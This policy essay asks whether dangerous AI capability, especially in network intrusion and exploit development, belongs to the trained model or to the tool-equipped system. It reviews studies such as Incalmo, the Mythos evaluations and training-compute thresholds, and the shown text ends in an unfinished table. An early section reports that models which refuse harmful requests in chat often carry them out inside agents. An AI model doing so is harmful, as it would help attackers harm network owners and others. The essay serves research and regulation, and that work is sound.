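# Attributing dangerous AI capability: the model or the tool-equipped system

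## What are a model, a tool and a system, and what is being attributed?

Some AI products can help a person do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. That ability may belong to the trained model at the product's core, or to the larger assembly of software and tools around it. Developers, regulators and courts take a position on this, whether or not they notice. A company that promises extra precautions once its model reaches some level of ability has to decide what to test. A legislature that places duties on AI systems has to decide whose system it means.

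A language model is physically a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model is good at continuing text. If a person in a chat window asks such a model how professionals find security holes in a company network, it gives a competent explanation, and nothing further happens unless the person acts on it. Suppose an engineer then runs the same weights inside a program that gives them a terminal (a command line on a real computer) and a vulnerability scanner (software that probes machines for known weaknesses). The program turns the model's text into commands, executes them, feeds the results back as new text and repeats the process. If this arrangement can break into a test network and the chat window cannot, which is dangerous, the weights or the arrangement?

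The capability can be attributed to the arrangement, since the weights alone never interacted with a network. It can also be attributed to the weights, since they took a great deal of money and skill to make, while the engineer's program may have taken a week and anyone else with the weights could write another. Both answers are reasonable. Which is better depends partly on how much each part contributes and partly on what the answer will be used for.

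The engineer's program differs from the chat window in more than having a scanner. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a plain language model with an agent, meaning a model inside software that lets it act over many steps. The agent receives long streams of documents, messages and tool results, while the plain model receives a short question. The agent's outputs become actions, and their consequences come back as further input. The software also shapes the model's reasoning by prompting it to plan, splitting tasks into smaller ones and keeping a memory between steps.

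These differences affect what an agent tends to do as well as what it can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out inside an agent, without any trick to get round the refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that an agent's prompts, tools and environment also need to be designed safely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is still preliminary. It also concerns propensity (how a system tends to behave) rather than capability (what it would usually succeed at if it tried). Safety assessments have historically concentrated on capability.

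### Where the model ends

Lawyers and engineers use "model" and "system" loosely, often for the same thing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, from governments, standards bodies and the academic literature. Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose own usage has changed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the system. By 2024 a single OECD document described it as a system component, a representation and a function from inputs to outputs, among other things.

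Sun and colleagues propose narrower definitions for present-day neural networks. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture (the exact specification of the computation that turns inputs into outputs). A system is one or more models, an interface that carries inputs from an environment and outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these to each other and to any additional components. On this account a model is never a system by itself, as is also the case under the EU's AI Act.

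To place a given element they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Only an element that meets both conditions is part of the model. Applied to the pieces of an ordinary chatbot, the test gives these results:

| Element | Trained parameters? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Model |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning attaches to a frozen model) | Yes | Model |
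| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | No | System, when stored with the deployment |
| Retrieval database (documents the system looks up while running) | No | System, when built into the deployment |
| Filter with hand-written rules | No | System |
| Filter produced by training | Yes | Model, in some cases |
| The user's question | No | Neither: it is input |

The architecture counts as part of the model even though it isn't trained, because parameters can do nothing without a specification of how to apply them. The adapter counts because it has no use alone, and Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as one model when they jointly produce an inference that they cannot produce separately. That rule seems to call for a different classification of the trained filter than the one in the table. A classifier that screens outputs for dangerous content can run on its own, so it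 looks like a second model in the same system rather than part of the first. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues do call filters system-level components.

Commercial labels do not follow the test. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also describes product-level safety filtering. A company that announces a new "model" is often selling a package of weights, filters and a system prompt.

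### Tools, scaffolds and safeguards

A tool is software, a data source or a device that a model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or the scanner in the engineer's program. The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop, manages the text it receives at each step and connects it to the tools. Usage varies here too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and keeps "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs tests and grades them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses access to a calculator app as its example of scaffolding, which makes the tool part of the scaffold. The two are worth distinguishing because a scaffold mostly organises the model's work, whereas a tool may do some of the work itself and often comes from a different firm.

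Safeguards, the measures that restrict what users can obtain, can be part of the model or the system. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so its effects stay with the weights unless further training removes them. Filters, monitoring and access limits belong to the system, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights.

Under the test of Sun and colleagues, a model with memory, planning modules and a mechanism for using tools makes up a system. They list whether the tools themselves belong to that system as an unresolved question, and that question matters most for the engineer's program.

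Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, give one answer in formal terms. They write an agent as a pair, A = (M, H), where M is a model with fixed parameters and H is the harness. The harness consists of two functions, φ and ψ. At each step φ takes the history of the task, τ, and a body of stored material, ρ, and builds from them the context c that the model receives:

c = φ(τ, ρ)

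The model generates an output y from that context, and ψ interprets the output as an action, which it may also alter or block:

a = ψ(y, τ, ρ)

The action produces a new observation, which joins the history, and the cycle repeats. The stored material ρ consists of memory, installed skills, plugins and tool specifications. Ruan and colleagues place all of it outside the agent.

That boundary suits their study of attacks in which the adversary cannot alter the weights or the harness but may have planted something in a plugin, because it puts the plugin outside the agent. The same boundary is awkward for judging danger, because the engineer's program would count as the same agent with or without the scanner, even if only one version could get into the network. A wider definition avoids this problem by treating a system as one or more models together with their scaffold, tools, interface, settings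 and safeguards. But the wider definition needs a limit, since including a search tool could mean including the whole web. A sensible limit is to count the tool as someone has connected it, with the permissions it has there, and to leave out whatever it gives access to.

### Elicited and supplied capability

Tools and scaffolds can add to what a system does in two ways. A tool or scaffold can let the model show a capability it already has (an elicited capability), or a tool can contribute a capability the model lacks (a supplied capability).

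An older result by Yao and colleagues, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, is a fairly clear case of elicitation. A simple scaffold raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74% on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The scaffold structured the model's reasoning but did not do the arithmetic for it, so the ability to solve the extra puzzles must already have been in the weights.

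As an example of a tool supplying a capability, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Schick and colleagues, who gave a model access to tools and tested it on questions about dates. It answered 27.3% correctly, against 3.9% for a similar model without tools and 0.8% for a larger one. Weights stop changing when training ends, so they cannot contain today's date, but a calendar can provide it. The larger model's poor score fits this explanation, because extra parameters do not help with a fact that arises after training. The comparison is imperfect because the models were similar but not identical. Both results also come from early systems, so they illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence of how large either effect is today.

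Most real tools both elicit capability the model already has and supply capability it lacks. A code interpreter executes long calculations exactly, which a model working in text alone does less reliably. It also returns error messages, which point out mistakes the model was already able to fix. A vulnerability scanner supplies a catalogue of known weaknesses and a way to check machines for them, but the model chooses where to look next and interprets the results. A rough way to separate the two effects is to vary one component at a time. If better prompting or more attempts get the model to the same result without the tool, the tool was mostly eliciting capability. It was mostly supplying capability if a much weaker model does nearly as well with it.

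The distinction matters for attribution because only the capability that a scaffold elicits comes with the weights. Every copy of the model has it, and someone may bring it out months after release with a better scaffold. A tool's maker can withdraw the capability that the tool supplies, and the same tool may work just as well with a rival model or for a person using no model.

### Four things to attribute

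People who ask whether the model or the system is dangerous may be asking about an evaluation result, the crossing of a threshold, a legal duty, or liability for harm.

An evaluation result is the simplest case. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, testing an agent means testing "the harness and the model working together". Even a plain question-and-answer test needs a prompt and some settings, so strictly speaking every result belongs to a system. A different scaffold often produces a substantially different score, so readers often treat such scores as a lower bound, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note.

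A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger precautions, and to say that a model has crossed one is to make a larger claim than any single test supports. The developer wants to know what anyone could get out of the model, not only what its own testers got. One can write this as a maximum:

C(m) = max score(s), over all systems s in S(m)

Here S(m) is the set of systems that people could build on model m, and it is hard to decide which systems to include. If every possible tool is allowed, a weak model gets credit for what any tool can do by itself, but if no tools are allowed, a strong model may look harmless. Any statement about "the model" therefore depends on which supplied capabilities are counted, and two developers can disagree about a threshold just because they count different ones.

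A legal duty falls on a person or a firm, and the model or system only serves to identify which one. For regulatory purposes, Sun and colleagues ask whether the model or system forms a separate unit, with a distinct actor who controls it. If practice changes so that the boundary no longer matches real control, they would revise the boundary or drop it. It can also make sense to give a duty to whoever is able to carry it out, wherever the danger arises. For example, a model developer can run output filters even though they are not part of the model.

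Liability for a particular harm is decided afterwards, based on who caused it and who was at fault. Technical definitions do not settle those questions, and the OECD explicitly declined to make its definition of an AI system determine liability. When a Shanghai court convicted the makers of the AlienChat app in 2025, it looked at how they had configured a third party's model.

The four can have different answers without contradiction. In the engineer's case, the test result belongs to the weights, scaffold and scanner together. The company that trained the weights might still treat its model as past the threshold because other engineers could assemble something similar. A statute might then require that company to restrict access, and a court might hold the engineer liable for aiming the program at someone else's network.

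### The actors

- **Model developer:** trains the model and decides whether to release the weights or only sell access.
- **Downstream developer:** builds a system on a model that someone else trained.
- **Tool maker:** produces the search engine, scanner or other tool, sometimes without AI in mind.
- **Deployer:** puts the finished system to work in its own operations or offers it to others.
- **User:** gives the system its tasks.
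- **Cloud provider:** rents out the computers on which models train and systems run.

One firm can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does by training models and running ChatGPT. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that most scaffolds are outside the control of the company that trained the model. Even a scaffold kit from the model developer leaves work to the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what several such kits provide and what the deployer has to add. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, includes permission controls and ways to narrow what an agent may do, but the deployer has to add a record of where data came from and where it went, and a way to reduce the authority one agent passes to another.

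## How much of a dangerous capability comes from the tools?

Researchers can estimate what tools contribute by testing one model with different tools, or different models with the same tools. Much of the useful evidence comes from computer security, where it is fairly easy to check whether an attack worked. These experiments test systems acting alone, unlike human uplift trials, which measure how much a system helps a person.

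### One model with different equipment

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of equipping Claude Sonnet 4 to break into computer networks. They set up 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, based on published network designs and reports of real breaches. An attacker had to take over other machines first and work inward from them to reach the valuable files or machines.

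In one arrangement, the model had a shell (a terminal) on a computer with access to the network, and a prompt written by the researchers and a security expert. The model chose every command itself and read the output. In the other, called Incalmo, the model planned in terms of five large tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialist programs called task agents carried them out. Despite their name, the task agents in the main experiment were ordinary software, containing procedures and exploits (working ways of using a known weakness) that security experts had developed. Two further services kept a record of the network and worked out possible routes through it, so the model did not have to keep track of every earlier output.

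Each arrangement had five attempts at each network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one valuable asset in at least one attempt. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks with the shell and in 37 with Incalmo. The gap remains if success is required in all five attempts, which Sonnet 4 achieved on 28 networks with Incalmo and none with the shell.

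A shell is itself a tool, so the comparison shows what specialist tools add to a general one, not what the model can do without tools. In the logs from the shell setup, 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to a successful attack, depending on the model and the network. Even when a model pursued a relevant task, it often got the commands wrong. These failures may help explain why the specialist tools add so much.

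Singer and colleagues then varied the parts of Incalmo one at a time. They used ten of the networks, or three for the most expensive tests.

| Change to Incalmo | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different models as planner, some of them small | 10 | Successes in 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| No access for the model to the record-keeping and route-finding services | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer successes |
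| 19 smaller operations in place of the five large tasks | 10 | No successes with any of the ten models |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 in place of one task agent | 3 | Successes in up to 3, depending on which agent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 in place of all the task agents | 3 | No successes |

The choice of model mattered much less than the tools. One of the networks is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Sonnet 4 with a shell extracted a single file from it, while Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, took data from every database when it had Incalmo. Since a much weaker model did so well with Incalmo, the tool seems to have mostly supplied the capability rather than elicited it from the model.

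The last three rows of the table complicate this reading. Every model failed with the 19 smaller operations even though they included ready-made exploits, so exploits alone were not enough. Sonnet 3.5 could also do some of the specialists' work. It succeeded on all three networks when it took over moving between machines, but its results with a single job depended on the job, and it failed on every network when it had to do all of them. A cap of ten interactions per task may have held it back.

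A likely explanation is that errors compound over many steps. If an attack needs 20 steps, it succeeds about 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable and about 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable. Real attackers can retry, so errors reduce their success less than these figures suggest, but the attacks in this study needed between 5 and 104 tasks. A tool that makes each step somewhat more reliable can turn near-total failure into regular success. The models could probably already do much of what was needed, but unreliably. If so, the jump from 3 networks to 37 overstates how much skill the tools added at each step.

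The size of the jump may also be specific to these networks, which had no defenders and contained only publicly known weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits*, a June 2025 account of an earlier round of the work, acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tooling with the test scenarios in mind. An attacker would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

Newer models depend on the toolkit less, so the same tools can contribute less from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts on the Equifax-style network when Anthropic gave it only a shell. It immediately recognised a known weakness and reproduced an existing exploit, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had misread the situation and given up early. Without the specialist toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on 5 of 9 test networks.

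Scaffolds can also change results greatly without adding outside expertise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives a clean example, though not a dangerous one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize runs the benchmark and tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

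Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6% respectively, and two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The gap was at least 35 percentage points at every setting, and the better result was also cheaper.

The Provider Adapter adds no knowledge of the games. It only keeps the model from losing its earlier work, so the ability to solve the games was already in the weights. Anyone who saw only the Standard score would have underestimated that ability. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company turned on settings that retain reasoning and condense conversations.

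These results also show a large difference between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. If OpenAI's threefold gain carries over to the same games, Sol would score about 23% with the better harness, still well below Astra's score with the worse one.

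### Different models with the same equipment

In security work, too, a new model can greatly change the results even when the tools stay the same. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which models had to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times.

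According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the experiment consisted of 250 trials, five for each of 50 flaws, so Mythos succeeded in 72.4% of them. Every trial began with a crash that someone had already found. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and other protections that a real attacker would have to defeat, and Anthropic designed and ran the test of its own product. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real browsers, but they do much less to explain the difference between the two models, since both worked under them.

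Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos in a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and nothing higher, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten targets. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos's capability to general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for it.

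Independent researchers have found smaller effects of the same sort. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used 30 web-security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed application and retrieves a hidden string of text. Their simplest system, one model that could use a terminal and run Python programs, solved 9 puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. They then added an evaluator to the GPT-5 system to criticise each proposed action, and later a planner as well. Both versions also solved 19.

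But the more elaborate scaffolds were more consistent. Bouchari and colleagues ran each version three times and counted a puzzle as solved if any run solved it. The simplest version solved 12 puzzles in all three runs, and the version with a planner and evaluator solved 16. The latter also needed fewer steps and cost about a third less. Consistency may not matter much to an attacker who can retry a single puzzle, but it matters a great deal in a long chain of steps like those in the Incalmo networks.

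Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and it too solved 19 puzzles. They conclude that general-purpose agents are strong competitors to purpose-built ones. The comparison is inexact because Claude Code ran a different model, Opus 4.5, and had one attempt per puzzle while the other systems had three. The result still supports their conclusion, since the best purpose-built system averaged fewer than 18 puzzles in a single run.

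METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result for general software tasks. METR is an organisation that estimates how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete half the time. It tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and neither product seemed to do better than METR's own default scaffolds. A common complaint, made in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that much of the recent gain in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's figures missed it because METR's scaffold was almost certainly worse. The comparison is evidence against the claim about the scaffold, at least for those two models and METR's tasks. It doesn't settle whether much of the gain came from the products, because people may get more from them in everyday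 work than a test of autonomous tasks would show.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step network attack. In April and May 2026, newer models went from completing part of the attack to finishing it. If the scaffold changed between tests, some of that progress may be due to the scaffold rather than the models.

Unlike in these studies, the equipment mattered enormously in Incalmo and the choice of model mattered little. The findings probably differ because the researchers added different things. Incalmo added working procedures that human experts had put into code. In the study by Bouchari and colleagues, every system already had a terminal and Python, and the planner and evaluator were further calls to the same model, so they brought no new expertise. METR compared competent scaffolds with each other. Rearranging a model's own work therefore seems to add little once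 a reasonable scaffold is in place, though the ARC-AGI-3 result shows how much capability a poor one can hide. Adding somebody else's expertise can improve performance far more, especially on long tasks where the model alone is unreliable.

### Could small models have found what Mythos found?

Whether the model or the system matters more became a public dispute when Anthropic restricted Mythos. If a good scaffold could get the same results from small models that anyone can download, withholding one powerful model would achieve little. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, made roughly this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, about two days after the announcement. He claimed that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting advantage lies in the expertise around a model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

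Fort gave eight smaller or cheaper models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler. One model recovered the full explanation and another nearly did, while a third classified the code as safe.

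The models had considerable help, though. Fort isolated the faulty function and supplied context about it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a penetration tester, points out that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also directed the models to the kind of arithmetic behind it. Mythos had to find both flaws in large codebases. Fort described his tests as narrow probes rather than trials of independent discovery, but people who cited his results often left out this limit.

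The original result was also weaker evidence of ability than it first appeared, because a model that reports flaws in most code will report one in the faulty code too. After publication, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD code to one of the small models, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but only one passed the repaired code every time, and three reported a flaw in it every time.

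Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Semgrep, which sells its own code scanners, asked five models to look for a flaw in the whole file, and then in the single function that contained it, with eight runs of each. This is closer to Anthropic's procedure, in which Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of Mythos a different file, in a priority order that Claude had worked out, and asked it in general terms to find a vulnerability.

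None of the five models fully explained either flaw when given whole files. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. On the FreeBSD file, it reached the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different problem. The models did much better when shown only the relevant function, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identifying the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. Semgrep concluded that models can find such flaws reliably only with very revealing hints. However, its FreeBSD results suggest that a strong model needs little more than to be shown the right function to find the easier flaw.

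A scaffold can choose the right place to look, and Fort tried to show this in a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. One call writes a security briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and several rounds of review try to weed out false alarms. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs when given the file that contained it, without being pointed to the function. Most of them also correctly passed the repaired version.

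Fort then ran the program over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's smallest models. It found at least one previously unfixed bug that a maintainer confirmed. Hundreds of candidates remained after the program's own filtering, and Fort's team examined the 30 or 40 most promising by hand with the help of coding assistants. People and other AI systems, which he does not name, therefore made part of the judgement. He does not report that the program rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

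Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, although the same model had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 reproduced only the FreeBSD flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Vidoc ran the models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The two vendors' prompts and scoring also differed, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference in results. But Opus 4.6's success in Vidoc's test shows that its failure in Semgrep's runs was not evidence that it lacked the ability.

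The evidence is much less favourable to small models on building exploits. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but he did not have them build or run anything. None thought of the method Mythos had used to get round a tight limit on space. Fort suggests that this may be a real boundary between models. The penetration tester's review cites ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, while GPT-5.5, a strong publicly available model, did so in one or two.

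Fort's general claim is therefore too broad, although parts of it are right. Many models can recognise an ordinary flaw when they see the right piece of code. A scaffold can do much of the searching by showing a cheap model all the code, but this produces false alarms that somebody has to sort out. Turning a flaw into a working attack still seems to depend heavily on the model, so the system's share of the capability varies between stages of an attack.

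### Dividing a joint result

Someone choosing what to regulate may still want a single number for the tools' share. We can calculate one from Incalmo's main result if we assume that its specialist tools would succeed in none of the 40 networks without a model to direct them. Here, "the model" means Sonnet 4 with its shell, and "the tools" means the specialist equipment.

If we count the model first, it gets credit for the 3 networks where it succeeded without the specialist tools, and the tools get credit for the 34 they added. But we could equally count the tools first. They then get 0, because they achieve nothing alone, and the model gets all 37.

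The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, avoids choosing an order. It gives each contributor the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could arrive. With two contributors there are two orders:

model's share = ½ × [3 + (37 − 0)] = 20

tools' share = ½ × [0 + (37 − 3)] = 17

| Method | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 3 | 34 |
| Tools first | 37 | 0 |
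| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 20 | 17 |

All three rows describe the same experiment, and none contains a mistake. They differ in how they credit the 34 networks where success needed both the model and the tools. The Shapley value splits those equally, 17 each, because it treats the contributors symmetrically. Nothing in the experiment makes an equal split more accurate than any other, though it may be a fair way for business partners to share a profit. When a capability depends on both parts together, there is no unique way to divide it between them, just as no particular part of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

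More common measures of a tool's effect usually use the same order implicitly. For example, a compute-equivalent gain expresses a tool's effect as the extra training compute that would improve the model as much as the tool does, so the model is counted first.

The inputs to the calculation are also uncertain. Singer and colleagues did not test Incalmo's tools with a simple fixed script in place of the language model. They did test Caldera, a conventional attack program with over 1,000 built-in actions, on ten of the networks, and it made little progress, which gives some support to the assumption of 0. But Incalmo's route-finding service can suggest what to attack next, and a script that followed its suggestions might do reasonably well. If such a script succeeded in 20 networks, the Shapley shares would be 10 for the model and 27 for the tools.

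The shares also depend on where we draw the line between model and tools. If we count the shell as a tool, the model alone scores 0, because weights with no connection to a network cannot break into it, and the model and the tools each get a Shapley share of 18.5. The shares change again when the model improves. Suppose a later model succeeded in 30 networks with only a shell, and still in 37 with Incalmo. The model's share would rise to 33.5 and the tools' share would fall to 3.5, although the tools had not changed. A law that assigned responsibility by these shares would need new figures with every release.

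Questions about removing or replacing a part have more definite answers. Without the specialist tools, Sonnet 4 failed in 34 of the 37 networks where it had succeeded with them. When Singer and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4 with another of the ten models, Incalmo still succeeded in most of the networks they tried it on. These answers are more useful than a percentage for deciding what to restrict, because they predict what a restriction would do. They also depend on what else is available, since withholding a model or tool has little effect if another can take its place.

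### Capabilities with other tools

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey and colleagues also use availability to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's contextual capabilities are what it can do with the resources and opportunities it has now. Its reachable capabilities include those and anything else it could come to do from its present position, for instance by acquiring a new tool. Its absolute capabilities are what it could do given any possible set of resources and opportunities.

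Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of 40 networks with a shell and in 37 with Incalmo, a specialist toolkit. Each result is a contextual capability of the model with that equipment. Singer and colleagues have released Incalmo's code publicly, so a model with a shell and internet access might be able to download and install it and reach the second result by itself. Their experiments did not test this. If a model could do this, leaving the toolkit out of a safety test would give only temporary reassurance.

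Models can also make their own tools. ARC Prize put GPT-6 Astra in another scaffold that let it write and run code, and it wrote software for each game, including search programs and simulations of the rules. In a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model wrote the specialised tools itself and was given only a place to run code.

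This weakens the distinction between elicited and supplied capability for systems with general-purpose tools. A specialist program supplies a capability if a human expert wrote it and the model could not have. If the model could have written the same program with a code interpreter and some time, the program elicits a capability that every copy of the weights already has. A test with a fixed set of tools measures contextual capability, and it is less informative about reachable capability as models get better at building or finding the tools they lack.

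Absolute capability does not depend on which tools a system has now, but it still requires a limit on which tools count. The same is true of the maximum capability over every system that people could build on a model. A realistic limit would depend on which tools an attacker could obtain and how well the model could use them.

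## Do training-compute thresholds miss capability that tools supply?

Testing a model with every tool an attacker might obtain is slow and can't begin until the model exists. Several governments have instead identified potentially dangerous models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. If a training run exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, the developer takes on extra duties regardless of what the model can do. The count doesn't include tools, so such a threshold can miss a system that owes much of its ability to them.

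### What the thresholds count

For an ordinary large language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The formula comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also work from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

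| Training compute | Where it applies | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | The model probably counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. Its provider has documentation and copyright duties. |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. |
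| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | The model comes within the state's law on frontier AI. |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US federal government, until 2025 | Developers had to report to the government under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. |

Exceeding the EU's 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* still listed it at 10²⁵. The EU had amended the AI Act two months earlier, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models continued as planned.

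For the EU figure, providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, for experiments that only informed staff, and for training a larger model that was then used to train a smaller one.

Ordinary software adds nothing to a model's training-compute total. Connecting a model to a vulnerability scanner would leave the model's total unchanged, even if a firm had spent years writing the scanner. A tool that is also a trained model has its own total. The Commission adds totals together when a developer merges the weights of several models, but this rule does not seem to apply when one model only calls another, because the calling model keeps its own weights.

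### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for the measure. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and these models tend to be more capable. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A government can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, before there is a finished model to test. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. A developer also cannot easily stay below a threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods this produces a weaker model.

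Training-compute thresholds also exclude small firms, because reaching them is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. In July 2024, they knew of only one model available in the EU that had officially passed 10²⁵, though estimates suggested that several others had. They knew of none anywhere that had officially passed 10²⁶.

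Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts how accurately a model predicts text, this accuracy predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. Tools weaken the link between compute and capability in particular.

### A tool's effect measured in training compute

To see how far tools could take a system past a training-compute threshold, we need to express their effect in terms of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) does this with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. The paper studies post-training enhancements, which are improvements added after the main training, such as tools, scaffolds and light fine-tuning.

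The calculation starts with a model trained with compute C and its score on some task with the enhancement. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that would score equally well without it. The gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

If a model with a search engine does as well as an unaided model trained with five times the compute, the search engine has a gain of 5 on that task.

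Davidson and colleagues used results from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. They often looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Their main figures for tools and scaffolds are now of historical interest because the models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

| Enhancement | Gain | Task | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
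|---|---|---|---|---|
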